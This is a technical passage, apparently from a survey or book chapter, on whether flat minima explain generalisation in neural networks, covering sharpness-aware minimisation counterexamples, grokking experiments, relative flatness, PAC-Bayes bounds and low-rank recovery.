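where w₁ is the starting point and w* is a ρ-flat minimum. If r exceeds ρ by no more than about 1/√T, the right side shrinks in proportion to 1/T. This is as fast as the usual rate for gradient descent on a smooth loss, although the highest loss within r need not be a smooth function of the parameters.

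The population risk can nevertheless be of order

η²(r − ρ)²T

which is a constant when η is fixed and r exceeds ρ by about 1/√T. In the problem that proves this, each example consists of 2ⁿ entries of +1 or −1, and each entry has a block of T parameters instead of a single one. A parameter counts towards the loss only if its sign matches the example's entry for its block. With probability above ½, some entry is +1 in every training example. In that entry's block, positive values then raise the loss on every training example, while negative values never affect the training loss.

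Training starts at the origin, which is already a perfect solution, and goes wrong as follows:

1. Because r is larger than ρ, raising one parameter of the block by r gives a loss of ½(r − ρ)², the highest within reach.
2. The gradient at that point has length r − ρ, so SA-GD lowers the parameter by η(r − ρ). The training loss stays at zero.
3. Raising the same parameter by r would now give a lower loss than before, so the next step uses a fresh parameter from the block.
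4. After T steps, T parameters equal −η(r − ρ). By Pythagoras's theorem, their distance from the origin is η(r − ρ)√T.
5. Half of all new examples have −1 as their entry for this block, and on those examples all T parameters count at once.

With a single parameter, SA-GD would take only one tiny step in the wrong direction. Repeating the construction in T perpendicular directions makes the steps add up. With η = ¼, T = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and r = 0.14, each step has length 0.01, but the final parameters are a distance of 1 from the starting point. The training loss is zero everywhere within 0.1 of the final parameters, yet their population risk is about 0.20. Averaging the parameters over the whole run lowers the risk to about 0.06, which is still far worse than the starting point's risk of zero.

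The theorem's conditions amount to 3ρ < η(r − ρ)√T ≤ 1, so the theorem covers flatness radii ρ below one third. The search radius r must also be larger than ρ, because otherwise SA-GD would find no loss near the origin and would stay there.

The proof also assumes that SA-GD always uses a harmful perturbation, although several tie for the highest loss at every step. If SA-GD instead changed u by r, which gives an equally high loss at the first step, u would move back and forth close to zero and the run would stay near the origin. The theorem therefore shows that SA-GD can fail on this problem, but not that every implementation would.

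### SAM can stop at the edge of a flat region

Finding the nearby point with the highest loss takes a lot of computation, so SAM steps a distance r uphill instead. Schliserman and colleagues prove the same upper bound for SAM's training loss as for SA-GD's, but for SAM the bound does not extend to the highest loss nearby. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) also warns that applying the gradient from the uphill point does not necessarily minimise the highest loss in the neighbourhood.

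A problem with one parameter shows the difference. Let the training loss be ½ · max(0, w)² for w between −1 and 1. The loss is zero for every negative w, so w = −½ is a ½-flat minimum. In the proof, SAM starts at w = 0. The gradient there is zero, so SAM never moves, although the loss reaches r²/2 within a distance r of that point.

SAM ends up close to the edge from any positive start, not only when it starts exactly there. Each step replaces w with (1 − η)w − ηr, and training stops once w is zero or negative, so SAM overshoots the edge by at most ηr. With η = ¼ and r = 0.2, a run that starts at 0.5 stops after five steps at about −0.03. SA-GD would continue from there towards −0.2, because the loss is still positive at some points within 0.2 of w.

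Making SAM generalise badly takes more work, because SAM doesn't move at all where the gradient is zero. Schliserman and colleagues use the fact that SAM stretches even the smallest gradient to length r. They start the run with a tiny slope and link the parameters of a block with terms of the form

½ · max(0, wⱼ − δⱼwⱼ₋₁)²

where δⱼ is a very small positive number. Once wⱼ₋₁ is negative, this term gives the loss a slight slope in wⱼ. SAM moves uphill by r along that slope, finds a much larger gradient, and lowers wⱼ by about ηr. The term for wⱼ is then zero, but the next term now has a slope, and the parameters fall one after another like dominoes.

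As in the trap for SA-GD, no training example penalises this block's parameters except through these tiny linking terms, but half of all new examples do. If ηr is at most 1/(2√T), then with probability at least one third the population risk is at least of order η²r²T. This bound is a constant when either the step size η or r is fixed and the other is about 1/√T. The linking terms would hardly move ordinary gradient descent, because its steps are proportional to the slope and the slopes of these terms can be made as small as needed.

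This last theorem assumes that some parameter vector fits every example perfectly, but not that the loss is zero in a ball around it. Schliserman and colleagues leave the case with such a ball to future work.

### Why ordinary gradient descent does better

Ordinary gradient descent would stay at the origin of the SA-GD problem, so that problem barely tests it. General theorems provide a more important comparison. For smooth convex losses that one parameter vector can fit perfectly, both full-batch and stochastic gradient descent reach a population risk of order 1/n after n steps with a step size of about 1/β, in any number of dimensions.

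The proofs use algorithmic stability, which measures how far the final parameters move when one example is left out of training. If they hardly move, the model can't depend much on any single example. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lei and Ying, 2020) uses this approach to obtain fast rates for stochastic gradient descent on data with little noise. *Beyond Lipschitz* (Nikolakakis, Haddadpour and colleagues, 2022) derives bounds for full-batch gradient descent.

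Stability also explains what goes wrong with SAM. One run might use the full training set and another the same set with one example missing. On a smooth convex loss, an ordinary gradient step of suitable size never moves two parameter vectors further apart, so only the missing example separates the runs, and its weight in the gradient is only 1/n. With SA-GD or SAM, the two runs may compute their gradients at points shifted by r in different directions, which can push them apart at every step even though they share nearly all their data.

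For n steps, a step size of about 1/β and a search radius no more than about 1/√n above ρ, Schliserman and colleagues obtain an upper bound on the population risk of order

1/n + r²n

The first term is the rate for ordinary gradient descent, and the second is the possible harm from looking for flatness. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the second term is 0.0001 at r = 0.0001, 0.01 at r = 0.001 and 1 at r = 0.01. When ρ is zero, this term has the same order as the lower bounds for SA-GD and SAM, so a better proof could not remove it. For r between zero and a positive ρ, there is a gap because the lower bound for SA-GD does not apply and the upper bound is useless unless r is well below 1/√n.

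Positive results for SAM also tend to assume a small radius r. For example, *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (Sun and Lin, 2026) requires r to be at most about 1/T² at a constant step size.

### Good flat minima and the worst case

Nobody trains models on losses like these, but Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, explain why a worst case should matter. Stochastic gradient descent and suitably regularised training succeed on every convex problem with bounded slopes, using a number of examples that does not depend on the dimension. A property that explains their success should therefore hold across all these problems, so one counterexample rules it out as a general explanation. This argument works well against a guarantee, but it gives little information about how often flat minima generalise poorly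 on ordinary data.

The counterexamples are compatible with a weaker claim: some flat minima generalise well, although flatness alone may not identify them. Schliserman and colleagues note that their first construction contains such minima. They must exist whenever all possible examples have zero loss throughout the same ball, because the centre of that ball is then a flat minimum with zero population risk.

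It is less clear what happens when the examples share no such ball. Burla and Livni come close to an answer using a problem with six parameters per example. With probability at least ½, every parameter vector whose training loss is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant. Regularised training still succeeds on this problem because it doesn't bring the training loss that close to the minimum. But their losses have kinks and curve upwards in every direction, so the training loss has a single minimum with no flat region around it. It remains open whether all the flat minima of a smooth convex problem can generalise badly.

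In a plain-language summary for the ICML 2026 conference, Schliserman and colleagues write that their findings "do not mean that flatness is useless". They present the results as a step towards working out when sharpness-aware training should help.

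## Grokking: does the flatter solution generalise?

Some networks memorise their training data first and learn the underlying rule only much later. Power and colleagues first described this behaviour and called it grokking. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks such as modular addition, where the network must predict the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Such a network soon fits every sum in its training set but does badly on the rest of the addition table. Its accuracy on the remaining sums then climbs suddenly to nearly 100%, often tens of thousands of steps later, when the training loss is already close to zero.

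A single grokking run therefore produces two solutions with the same architecture and training data, only one of which generalises. For flatness to guarantee generalisation, it must be sufficient, which would mean the memorising solution could not be flat. The main defence of flatness in grokking is that it is necessary, which would mean only that the generalising solution could not be sharp. Even if that is right, it does not rule out flat solutions that fail to generalise.

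### Relative flatness

That defence uses a measure from Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*. It looks at one layer and multiplies the curvature by the size of the weights:

κ = Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) · trace(Hᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of the layer's outputs, wᵢ holds the weights that feed output i, and Hᵢⱼ is the block of the Hessian for wᵢ and wⱼ. Despite the name, a low κ means a flat solution. With a single output, κ is |w|² times the trace of the layer's Hessian. Multiplying w by α and dividing the previous layer by α divides that trace by α², so κ stays the same.

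The link to new data comes from a simple identity. If φ is the vector of features that enters the layer and A is any matrix, then w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ. A small change in the features has the same effect as a change in the weights in proportion to their size. A low κ therefore means that the training loss hardly rises when the features of the training points move a little and their labels stay the same. To get from there to the generalisation gap, Petzka and colleagues need several conditions:

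- Every input has one correct label, and inputs with the same features have the same label.
- Labels are approximately constant in a small neighbourhood of each training point in feature space.
- The training points are representative, meaning that spreading each one out slightly in feature space gives a good approximation to the true distribution.
- The parameters are at a local minimum of the training loss.

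The first condition excludes label noise, and with it most of the memorising networks in earlier sections. If the distribution in feature space is also smooth, the generalisation gap is, with probability 1 − Δ, at most about

n^(−2/(4+m)) · (κ/2m + C₁ + C₂/√Δ)

where m is the number of features. With 128 features, halving this bound takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as much data. Lowering κ also reduces only the first term. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the largest possible loss, which can grow when a network becomes more confident, so a κ of zero does not give a small bound.

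The evidence for a correlation is better. Across 110 minima of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, κ correlated more closely with the generalisation gap than the trace of the Hessian, the size of the weights and two other measures. The correlation disappeared in synthetic data where labels were not locally constant. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) reports a strong positive correlation for a version of κ adapted to convolutional layers.

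### Making networks sharp on purpose

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tracked the relative flatness measure κ during grokking. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the examples in a modular arithmetic task for a million steps, with strong weight decay and three random seeds. κ stayed high while the network memorised and dropped sharply around when it began to generalise. Neural collapse, in which the features of each class cluster around a single point, began earlier.

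This timing fits the claim that flatness is necessary, but Han and colleagues found that the training points also became more representative as validation accuracy rose. The conditions the theory relies on therefore improved at the same time as κ.

They therefore also added a term that rewards a high κ to the training objective. The networks still fitted nearly all their training data but did worse on validation data. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

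| Model and data | Accuracy without the sharpness term | Accuracy with it | κ with it | Highest κ possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 43% | 38% | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, movie-review sentences | 44% | 38% | over 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, movie-review sentences | 45% | 37% | over 600 | 720 |

When they removed the term partway through training, accuracy rose to about the normal level and κ fell (to 1.91 on CIFAR-10). But they also changed other settings to help the network recover. On CIFAR-10, they raised the step size tenfold, then decreased it on a schedule, and added weight decay. Removing the term may therefore not explain the whole recovery.

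The experiment also probably does not isolate sharpness. Han and colleagues replaced κ with a simpler upper bound, the relative sharpness from the work on adversarial examples, |W|² · |φ|² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), where W holds the last layer's weights and pⱼ is the probability of class j. To keep training stable, they fixed |φ| at 1 and capped |W|, at 50 for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the sum is at most 0.9, when all classes are equally likely, so the measure cannot exceed 2,500 × 0.9 = 2,250. The measured value is 98% of that. The term had pushed the weights to their cap and made the probabilities in the formula almost even across the classes (a temperature setting softens them first). The intervention therefore showed that large last-layer weights and very uncertain predictions can hurt accuracy, which is narrower than showing that sharpness hurts it.

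Their other runs are evidence that flatness is not necessary for generalisation. With a sharpness term a tenth as strong, the CIFAR-10 network stayed sharp, yet its validation accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With a weight cap of 20, κ was again high and accuracy was about 75%. A few sharp networks that generalise are enough to refute the strict claim that flatness is necessary, even if many others generalise badly.

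Han and colleagues do not claim that flatness is sufficient. They note that a flat network whose features are not representative need not generalise.

### One classifier, many values of the measure

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) describes a further problem with the upper bound. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the class scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, a two-class classifier with one feature and weights 1 and −1 makes the same predictions as one with weights 2 and 0, or 101 and 99. The exact κ is the same for all three because it depends only on the differences between the weights, but the upper bound uses |W|², which is 2, 4 and 20,002 respectively.

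Opazo used 45 pairs of networks to test whether this matters for training. The two networks in each pair made the same predictions, but the bound was 100 times larger for one than for the other. After one training step that included the sharpness term, their predictions differed in every pair. In five residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, some predicted probabilities differed by at least 0.99. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class beforehand removed the discrepancy.

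A factor of 100 is far more than ordinary training produces. In normally trained residual networks, the redundant part of the weights inflated the bound by 10 to 12% at first, and by less as weight decay took effect. But in networks trained on modular addition, the bound was more than 100 times the exact κ even without that part.

Opazo also repeated the long CIFAR-10 experiments. Networks trained with the sharpness term fell 10.6 percentage points behind on average, and recovered after the term was removed and other settings were changed with it. The loss of accuracy is therefore real, but the resemblance to grokking is weaker, because none of the five networks both fully memorised its training data and fell at least ten points behind. Three did only the first, and two did only the second. Opazo concludes that these runs do not settle whether low exact κ is necessary.

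The same paper corrects a theorem about adversarial examples. Walter and colleagues had argued that low relative sharpness limits how much the loss can rise when an input changes slightly. Opazo shows that their proof omits the slope of the loss at individual examples, which is zero only on average at a minimum, and gives a corrected bound that includes it. In one counterexample, three training examples share the input x = 1, but two are labelled 1 and one is labelled 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. Moving x to 0.99 raises the loss on an example labelled 1 by 0.0023, over 210 times what the original theorem allows.

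### Flat networks that never grok

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* directly tests whether flatness is sufficient for generalisation, by using SAM to make networks flat and checking whether they grok. The task is addition modulo 97 or 113, with 30% of the sums used for training. Each run trained a transformer with one or two layers on all the training sums at every step, using AdamW with SAM, weight decay, both or neither. The experiments covered nine values of the SAM radius and five random seeds. A run counted as a success if accuracy exceeded 99% on both training and validation sums.

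All 180 runs with SAM alone failed, as did all 20 runs with neither SAM nor weight decay. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, some with SAM and some without, 198 succeeded. The table gives averages for one-layer networks trained on addition modulo 113, with a SAM radius of 0.75.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness (upper bound) | Accuracy on new sums |
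|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | 0.0021 | 48 | 31% |
| SAM | 0 of 5 | 0.00025 | 2.7 | 45% |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 0.055 | 9.2 | 100% |
| SAM and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 1.2 | 1,600 | 100% |

The networks trained with SAM alone were over 200 times flatter, measured by largest eigenvalue, than those trained with weight decay alone. They were also the flattest by the other two measures, relative flatness and the largest eigenvalue divided by the squared length of the parameter vector. Any limit on sharpness loose enough to include the networks that generalised would therefore also include the SAM-only networks. These got more new sums right than the roughly 1% expected from guessing, but they had not learned to add.

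The results are also evidence against flatness being necessary for generalisation. Among the runs without SAM, relative flatness was 9.2 for the networks that generalised and 48 for those that did not, which is the order Han and colleagues would expect. But the networks trained with both SAM and weight decay generalised with a value of 1,600. The two-layer networks trained with weight decay alone had values in the millions. Those values are less reliable, because average validation accuracy had dropped below 90% by the end of training, which suggests that some runs became unstable after they had generalised.

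The paper objects that relative flatness depends on the network's confidence, but under cross-entropy the same is true of the largest eigenvalue, which the paper treats as the more accurate measure. Without weight decay, a network can keep growing more confident for thousands of steps after it has memorised its data, and this probably explains much of its flatness. The experiments show that flatness by the usual measures is not sufficient for generalisation, but they do not test a measure that corrects for confidence.

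SAM did help networks that also had weight decay. In the best case, a one-layer network learned addition modulo 97 in about 2,800 passes over the data instead of 11,200. Each SAM step computes two gradients, so this fourfold reduction in passes halved the computation. With two layers, SAM at most halved the number of passes, so it saved no computation.

The paper's explanation for the speed-up is that SAM makes memorising solutions less stable. Near a minimum, SAM behaves roughly as if a curvature of λ were λ(1 + γλ), where γ grows with the SAM radius. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent can settle at any sharpness up to 4. If γ is also 0.5, SAM can settle only up to 2, so it would leave a memorising solution with a sharpness of 3. The proof covers a two-layer ReLU network with squared loss, and the same limits may not apply to transformers trained with cross-entropy. In the fastest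 case, the final network was sharper than with weight decay alone (0.73 against 0.16).

### A large basin first, a smaller one later

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured flatness by volume. They moved a trained network's parameters in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of each layer's weights, and recorded the distance r at which the training loss passed a threshold. The estimated volume is proportional to the average of rᴺ, where N is the number of parameters. It includes only the region reachable in a straight line from the trained parameters, which avoids the infinite volumes that rescaling the layers produces. Because N is large, the longest distance dominates the average.

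They applied this to a small network with one hidden layer that groks modular arithmetic. Between 500 and 5,000 passes over the data, the training loss hardly changed, but the volume shrank steadily, even while test accuracy was not improving. Test accuracy then rose sharply. The network first found a large basin with poor test performance and later a much smaller one with good performance, so by this measure flatness was neither sufficient nor necessary for generalisation.

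A comparison on MNIST gave a similar result without grokking. Fan and colleagues trained one network on 60 images and another on all 60,000, then measured the volume of each network's basin using only the loss on the 60 images. Both networks fitted those images, but the one trained on 60 had the larger volume and the lower test accuracy, 67.5% against 97.7%. Its volume was still larger under a stricter loss threshold. Volume does not correct for confidence either. Under cross-entropy, a more confident network starts further below the threshold, which can make its basin look larger.

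When the training set stayed the same, flatter minima often generalised better. SAM and small batches both gave larger volumes and somewhat higher test accuracy. Networks trained with additional mislabelled images still fitted the original images, but had much smaller volumes and generalised poorly. Fan and colleagues infer that most sharp minima generalise poorly, though a few generalise very well, and that gradient descent rarely finds those few without more data. In grokking, gradient descent found a good sharp minimum after longer training on the same data.

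## Guarantees that combine flatness with a second quantity

In the grokking experiments, SAM made networks flat, but the networks generalised only with weight decay. This suggests that flatness needs a second condition, and earlier sections described three. Qiao and Wang add low confidence, which can be measured from the network's outputs at the training points. Petzka and colleagues add representative data and locally constant labels, which cannot be confirmed from the training data. The third, a small norm, is easy to measure, but in high dimensions it gives the better guarantee on its own. Other guarantees combine flatness with the size of the weights relative to noise, with low-rank structure, with calibration, or with how much the weights vary between training sets.

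### Averaging over noisy parameters

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bounds the population risk of a network after random noise has changed its parameters. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, the argument has four steps:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over parameter vectors. A simple choice is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance σ² for every parameter.
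2. For any one parameter vector, let Δ be the amount by which its population risk exceeds its training loss. Large values of Δ are so unlikely that the average of e^(2(n−1)Δ²) over all possible training sets is at most n. The prior does not depend on the data, so the limit still holds after averaging over the prior.
3. After training, add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every parameter. This gives a second distribution, centred on the trained vector w. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, is |w|²/(2σ²).
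4. The average of any quantity under the second distribution is at most this divergence plus the logarithm of the prior average of the quantity's exponential. Apply this to 2(n−1)Δ².

With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

risk of the noisy network ≤ its training loss + √((|w|²/(2σ²) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)))

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, use a version with a larger constant. They split the noisy network's training loss into the loss at w and the average rise that the noise causes, which they call expected sharpness. For very small noise, this rise is about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian.

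Flatness controls only that rise. It allows a larger σ, but how large σ must be depends on |w|. The square root falls below 0.1 only if |w|²/σ² is at most about 0.04n. Weight decay lowers |w|, but Granziol found that it can also raise the curvature, so the bound may improve while the network becomes sharper.

Both parts can be computed from the weights and the training data, so this guarantee is easy to check, but it is usually too loose. At the noise level just described, the noise vector is about 5√(k/n) times as long as w, where k is the number of parameters. A network with as many parameters as examples would therefore have to tolerate noise about five times as long as w. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a tighter bound by tuning the noise and the prior numerically. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes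 the result as the first informative numerical bound for a deep network.

### The memorising network under noise

The three-point logistic network, which memorises its labels with outputs of ±γ, shows what the second term adds. The squared length of its parameter vector is γ² + 36γ, of which 9γ comes from the first hidden unit, 27γ from the second and γ² from the output bias.

The squared gradient of the output at x = 1 is 44γ + 1, so noise of variance σ² shifts that output by a random amount with a standard deviation of about σ√(44γ + 1). When this equals γ, the output has the wrong sign about one time in six. The network therefore tolerates a noise variance of at most about γ²/(44γ + 1), which is close to γ/44 for large γ. The ratio of squared norm to noise variance is then

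44γ + 1,585 + 36/γ

| γ | Squared norm | Noise variance tolerated | Ratio | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0.022 | 1,665 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 205 | 0.11 | 1,812 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 460 | 0.23 | 2,029 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 1,120 | 0.45 | 2,467 | 0.0000006 |

The sharpness goes to zero, but the ratio never falls below about 1,660. This calculation is rough because it treats the output as linear in the noise, but the error is small. At γ = 20, the products of noise terms that it ignores have a standard deviation below 1, compared with an output of 20, and the noise rarely switches a hidden unit on or off.

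With only three examples the bound would be useless for any network, so it matters how the ratio grows with n. In Qiao and Wang's network for n points, the squared norm is of order n²γ and the tolerated variance is of order γ/n². The ratio therefore grows like n⁴, but the bound is useful only if the ratio stays well below n. Other memorising networks have the same problem. If the labels are coin flips, every network has an error rate of one half on fresh labels, so a valid bound must be at least one half with high probability.

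Multiplying the curvature by the squared norm would not work as a substitute for the bound. At γ = 20 that product is only about 0.0007. The quadratic approximation predicts that noise with a variance of about 300,000 would raise the training loss by 0.1, but a variance of 0.45 is enough to flip outputs. The curvature at the exact solution describes only the flat tail of the logistic loss, and realistic noise pushes the outputs out of that tail.

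A small norm and a large flat region are not enough either. The bad minimum that Schliserman and colleagues built for a convex problem has a parameter vector of length 1 and zero training loss everywhere within a distance of ½. But the problem has 2ⁿ parameters, and about half of them affect any given example. Keeping the total noise on those parameters within ½ limits the variance per parameter to about 2^(−n−1), so the ratio is about 2^(n+1).

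### The bound behind SAM

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM with a bound of the same kind. It replaces the average loss under noise with the highest training loss within a distance ρ of w. Apart from smaller terms, it reads

population risk ≤ highest training loss within ρ + √(k · ln(1 + |w|²/ρ²) / (n − 1))

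The left side is the risk of the trained network without noise. To obtain this term, Foret and colleagues assume that adding noise does not lower the population risk. They expect this to hold for a fully trained network, but the training set cannot confirm it because the assumption concerns new data.

When a network has more than about 1.45n parameters (k > 1.45n), the bound can't guarantee better performance than a constant guess. If ρ is smaller than |w|, the logarithm is at least ln 2 and the square root exceeds 1. If ρ is at least |w|, the ball around w contains the all-zero network, so the highest loss in the ball is at least that of a constant guess. The last step of the proof loosens the bound by a factor of four inside the square root, but removing that slack only raises the threshold to about 5.8n.

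Foret and colleagues use the theorem to motivate SAM, but replace the theorem's second term with ordinary weight decay. SAM as they proposed it therefore minimises the highest nearby loss plus a penalty on |w|². In their experiments, SAM lowered the test error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, with weight decay in both cases. The grokking runs that used SAM alone had no weight decay, so they left out the penalty that replaces the bound's second term.

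### Do the two quantities predict generalisation together?

A loose bound may still rank networks correctly. Neyshabur and colleagues trained a VGG network on parts of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. In some comparisons, the networks trained on random labels were the flatter ones. At equal expected sharpness, however, they had larger norms than the networks trained on true labels. (The noise on each weight grew with the size of that weight, so the implied prior depended on the trained network. The theorem does not allow this, so these results show a correlation and are not valid bounds.)

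In a second test, they trained on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but test error rose with the number of random labels. Flatness alone predicted this poorly, and flatness combined with the norm did better. In a third test, on networks of different widths trained on MNIST, the combination no longer explained why wider networks generalised better once they had more than 128 hidden units.

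*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) describes that study as small and reports discouraging results from a much larger one, with over 10,000 networks and more than 40 measures. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two measures combining sharpness and norm in a single number had rank correlations with generalisation of only 0.360 and 0.398. Removing the norm hardly changed these correlations.

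Cheng and colleagues suspected that the fixed formulas were at fault, so they instead compared pairs of trained networks in which one was both flatter and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap. For an 18-layer residual network without batch normalisation, the trace of the Hessian and the parameter norm gave the wrong order in 49.5% of pairs, no better than chance. When they measured the rise in loss under noise half the size of each weight, the figure fell to 3.4%. This fits the three-point example, where using realistic noise avoids the misleading result given by curvature at the solution.

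The parameter norm worked less well across architectures. When four architectures were pooled, it put 29.9% of pairs in the wrong order, even with the larger noise. Replacing it with the "function norm" lowered this to 2.1%. The function norm is the overall size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting the average score for each input. It can be computed without labels and is close to a measure of confidence.

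Part of this success probably comes from how the comparison was made. Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in loss, which tends to grow with the size of a network's outputs even when the error rate stays the same. For a wide residual network without batch normalisation, the function norm and the noise-based measure still gave the wrong order in 31.3% of pairs, and this failure is unexplained.

### Low-rank structure

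In some problems, flat minima generalise because the target has a simple structure. *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) studies an unknown d₁ × d₂ matrix M of low rank r. The training data are m numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries of M. The model is a product LRᵀ, where L and R each have k columns, and k may be far larger than r. It is trained with squared loss, and many different matrices usually fit the data exactly.

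Ding and colleagues measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, with an adjustment when d₁ and d₂ differ. If the weights in the sums are independent Gaussians, every flattest exact fit equals M with high probability. The result requires m to be at least a constant times r·max(d₁, d₂), and the smaller dimension to be at least of order log m. These conditions do not depend on the number of columns k, so adding parameters does not weaken the guarantee.

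The reason is clearest when the data include every entry of M. The adjusted trace is then 2(|L|² + |R|²), where |L|² and |R|² are the sums of the squared entries. Over all factorisations X = LRᵀ of a matrix X, the smallest value of |L|² + |R|² is twice the sum of X's singular values, a sum called the nuclear norm. Minimising the nuclear norm tends to set many singular values to zero, which gives a low rank. With incomplete data, the flattest fit minimises the nuclear norm of D₁XD₂, where D₁ and D₂ depend on the measurements. For Gaussian measurements both are close to the identity, so the flattest fit behaves much like the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Statisticians already knew that the latter recovers M.

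For example, suppose every entry of a 2 × 2 matrix M is 1 and we observe all but the lower-right entry. An exact fit can put any value x there. The lowest possible trace for each x is 13.9 at x = 0, 12 at x = 1 and 16 at x = 2, and the minimum is exactly at x = 1, where the fitted matrix has rank 1. If the hidden entry were 5, however, M would have rank 2 and the flattest fit would still put 1 there, so the flattest fit recovers M only if M has low rank.

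The guarantee for randomly missing entries is weaker. Ding and colleagues prove only that the flattest fit is approximately right, and their result requires more observed entries than nuclear-norm methods do, though their experiments suggest that recovery is exact.

They also cover a small neural network whose hidden units square their inputs and whose output weights are fixed at +1 or −1. If the inputs are Gaussian and a network of the same type with r hidden units generated the labels, the flattest fit recovers that network's function from on the order of r·d examples, where d is the input dimension. A squared unit is non-zero at almost every input, so it cannot be active on only one training point, as a ReLU unit with a bias can.

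We can compute the rank of the fitted matrix even though we don't know the rank of M. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2 has only 396 free numbers. If such a matrix exactly matches 2,000 Gaussian measurements chosen independently of M, coincidence is essentially impossible. We can therefore confirm the second condition from the training data, but the evidence is the low rank of the fit, and flatness is only the means of finding it. We can't do this check in the 2 × 2 example, because a rank-1 matrix of that size has three free numbers and we observed only three entries.

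### Calibration and the soft rank

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, keep the idea of flatness but change the measure. Their soft rank of the Hessian is

h₁/(h₁ + λ) + h₂/(h₂ + λ) + …

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues and λ is the strength of the weight decay. An eigenvalue much larger than λ counts as almost 1, and one much smaller counts as almost 0. With λ = 0.001 and a million parameters, a solution with curvature 100 in a single direction has a soft rank of about 1, while one with curvature 0.01 in every direction has a soft rank of about 909,000. The soft rank therefore orders these two solutions as the trace does.

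The main result is that, as n grows, the expected generalisation gap approaches the soft rank divided by n, up to an error that shrinks with λ. It makes several assumptions:

- The loss belongs to a standard family that includes cross-entropy and squared loss.
- The model is calibrated at the parameters that minimise the regularised population loss.
- The model's errors and its uncertainty are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs.
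- The best parameters are unique, and training approaches them as the data set grows.

The last assumption comes from classical statistics, where the model's size stays fixed as the amount of data grows. It poorly describes a network with more parameters than examples.

If the model is not calibrated, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by a second factor, the ratio of error to uncertainty. The error is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, and the uncertainty is the error the model would have if its probabilities were right. A calibrated model has a ratio of 1. Their formula builds on the Takeuchi information criterion, a classical estimate of the generalisation gap that also uses the covariance of the gradients. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization and generalization* (2019) had already noted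 that the Hessian alone does not capture the covariance of the data.

The memorising network shows how badly the training data can underestimate this second factor. With outputs of ±γ, the network's ratio is e^(−γ) on the training data and (e^γ + e^(−γ))/2 on fresh coin-flip labels. At γ = 10 these are 0.000045 and about 11,000, which differ by a factor of more than 200 million. Shoham and colleagues prove more generally that if a network gives every recorded label a probability of at least 1 − ε, its ratio on the training data is at most 2ε.

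The soft rank itself is harder to make misleadingly small through confident predictions, because λ shrinks along with the curvature. One example is a two-layer ReLU network without an output bias, at a minimum of the logistic loss plus weight decay, with correct outputs of size γ at every training point. Setting the slope along the parameter vector to zero gives λ = 2γ(1 − p)/|θ|², where p is the probability of the recorded label. The curvature of the outer-product term in the same direction is 4γ²p(1 − p)/|θ|², which is 2γp times λ. At γ = 10, this direction alone adds about 0.95 to the soft rank of that term, however small the curvature is in absolute terms.

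Shoham and colleagues tested the soft rank on three small architectures and three image data sets, varying the training-set size, batch size, step size and strength of weight decay. Computed from the training data, the soft rank had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. The correlation weakened as overfitting increased.

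The training set can be used to check the soft rank in this guarantee, but not calibration on new data. A training ratio close to zero is a useful warning that the estimate may be unreliable, but the ratio is also close to zero when a network has correctly learned clean labels.

### How the weights vary between training sets

Peng and colleagues instead combine flatness with how the trained weights vary between training samples. Their starting point is that a model whose weights contain little information about its training examples cannot have a large expected generalisation gap. For stochastic gradient descent the amount of information can be infinite, so they compare the trained weights with nearby auxiliary weights that contain less. Their bound includes a penalty for the difference in loss between the two. This penalty is small if networks trained on different samples differ mainly along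 flat directions, because the loss changes little along those directions.

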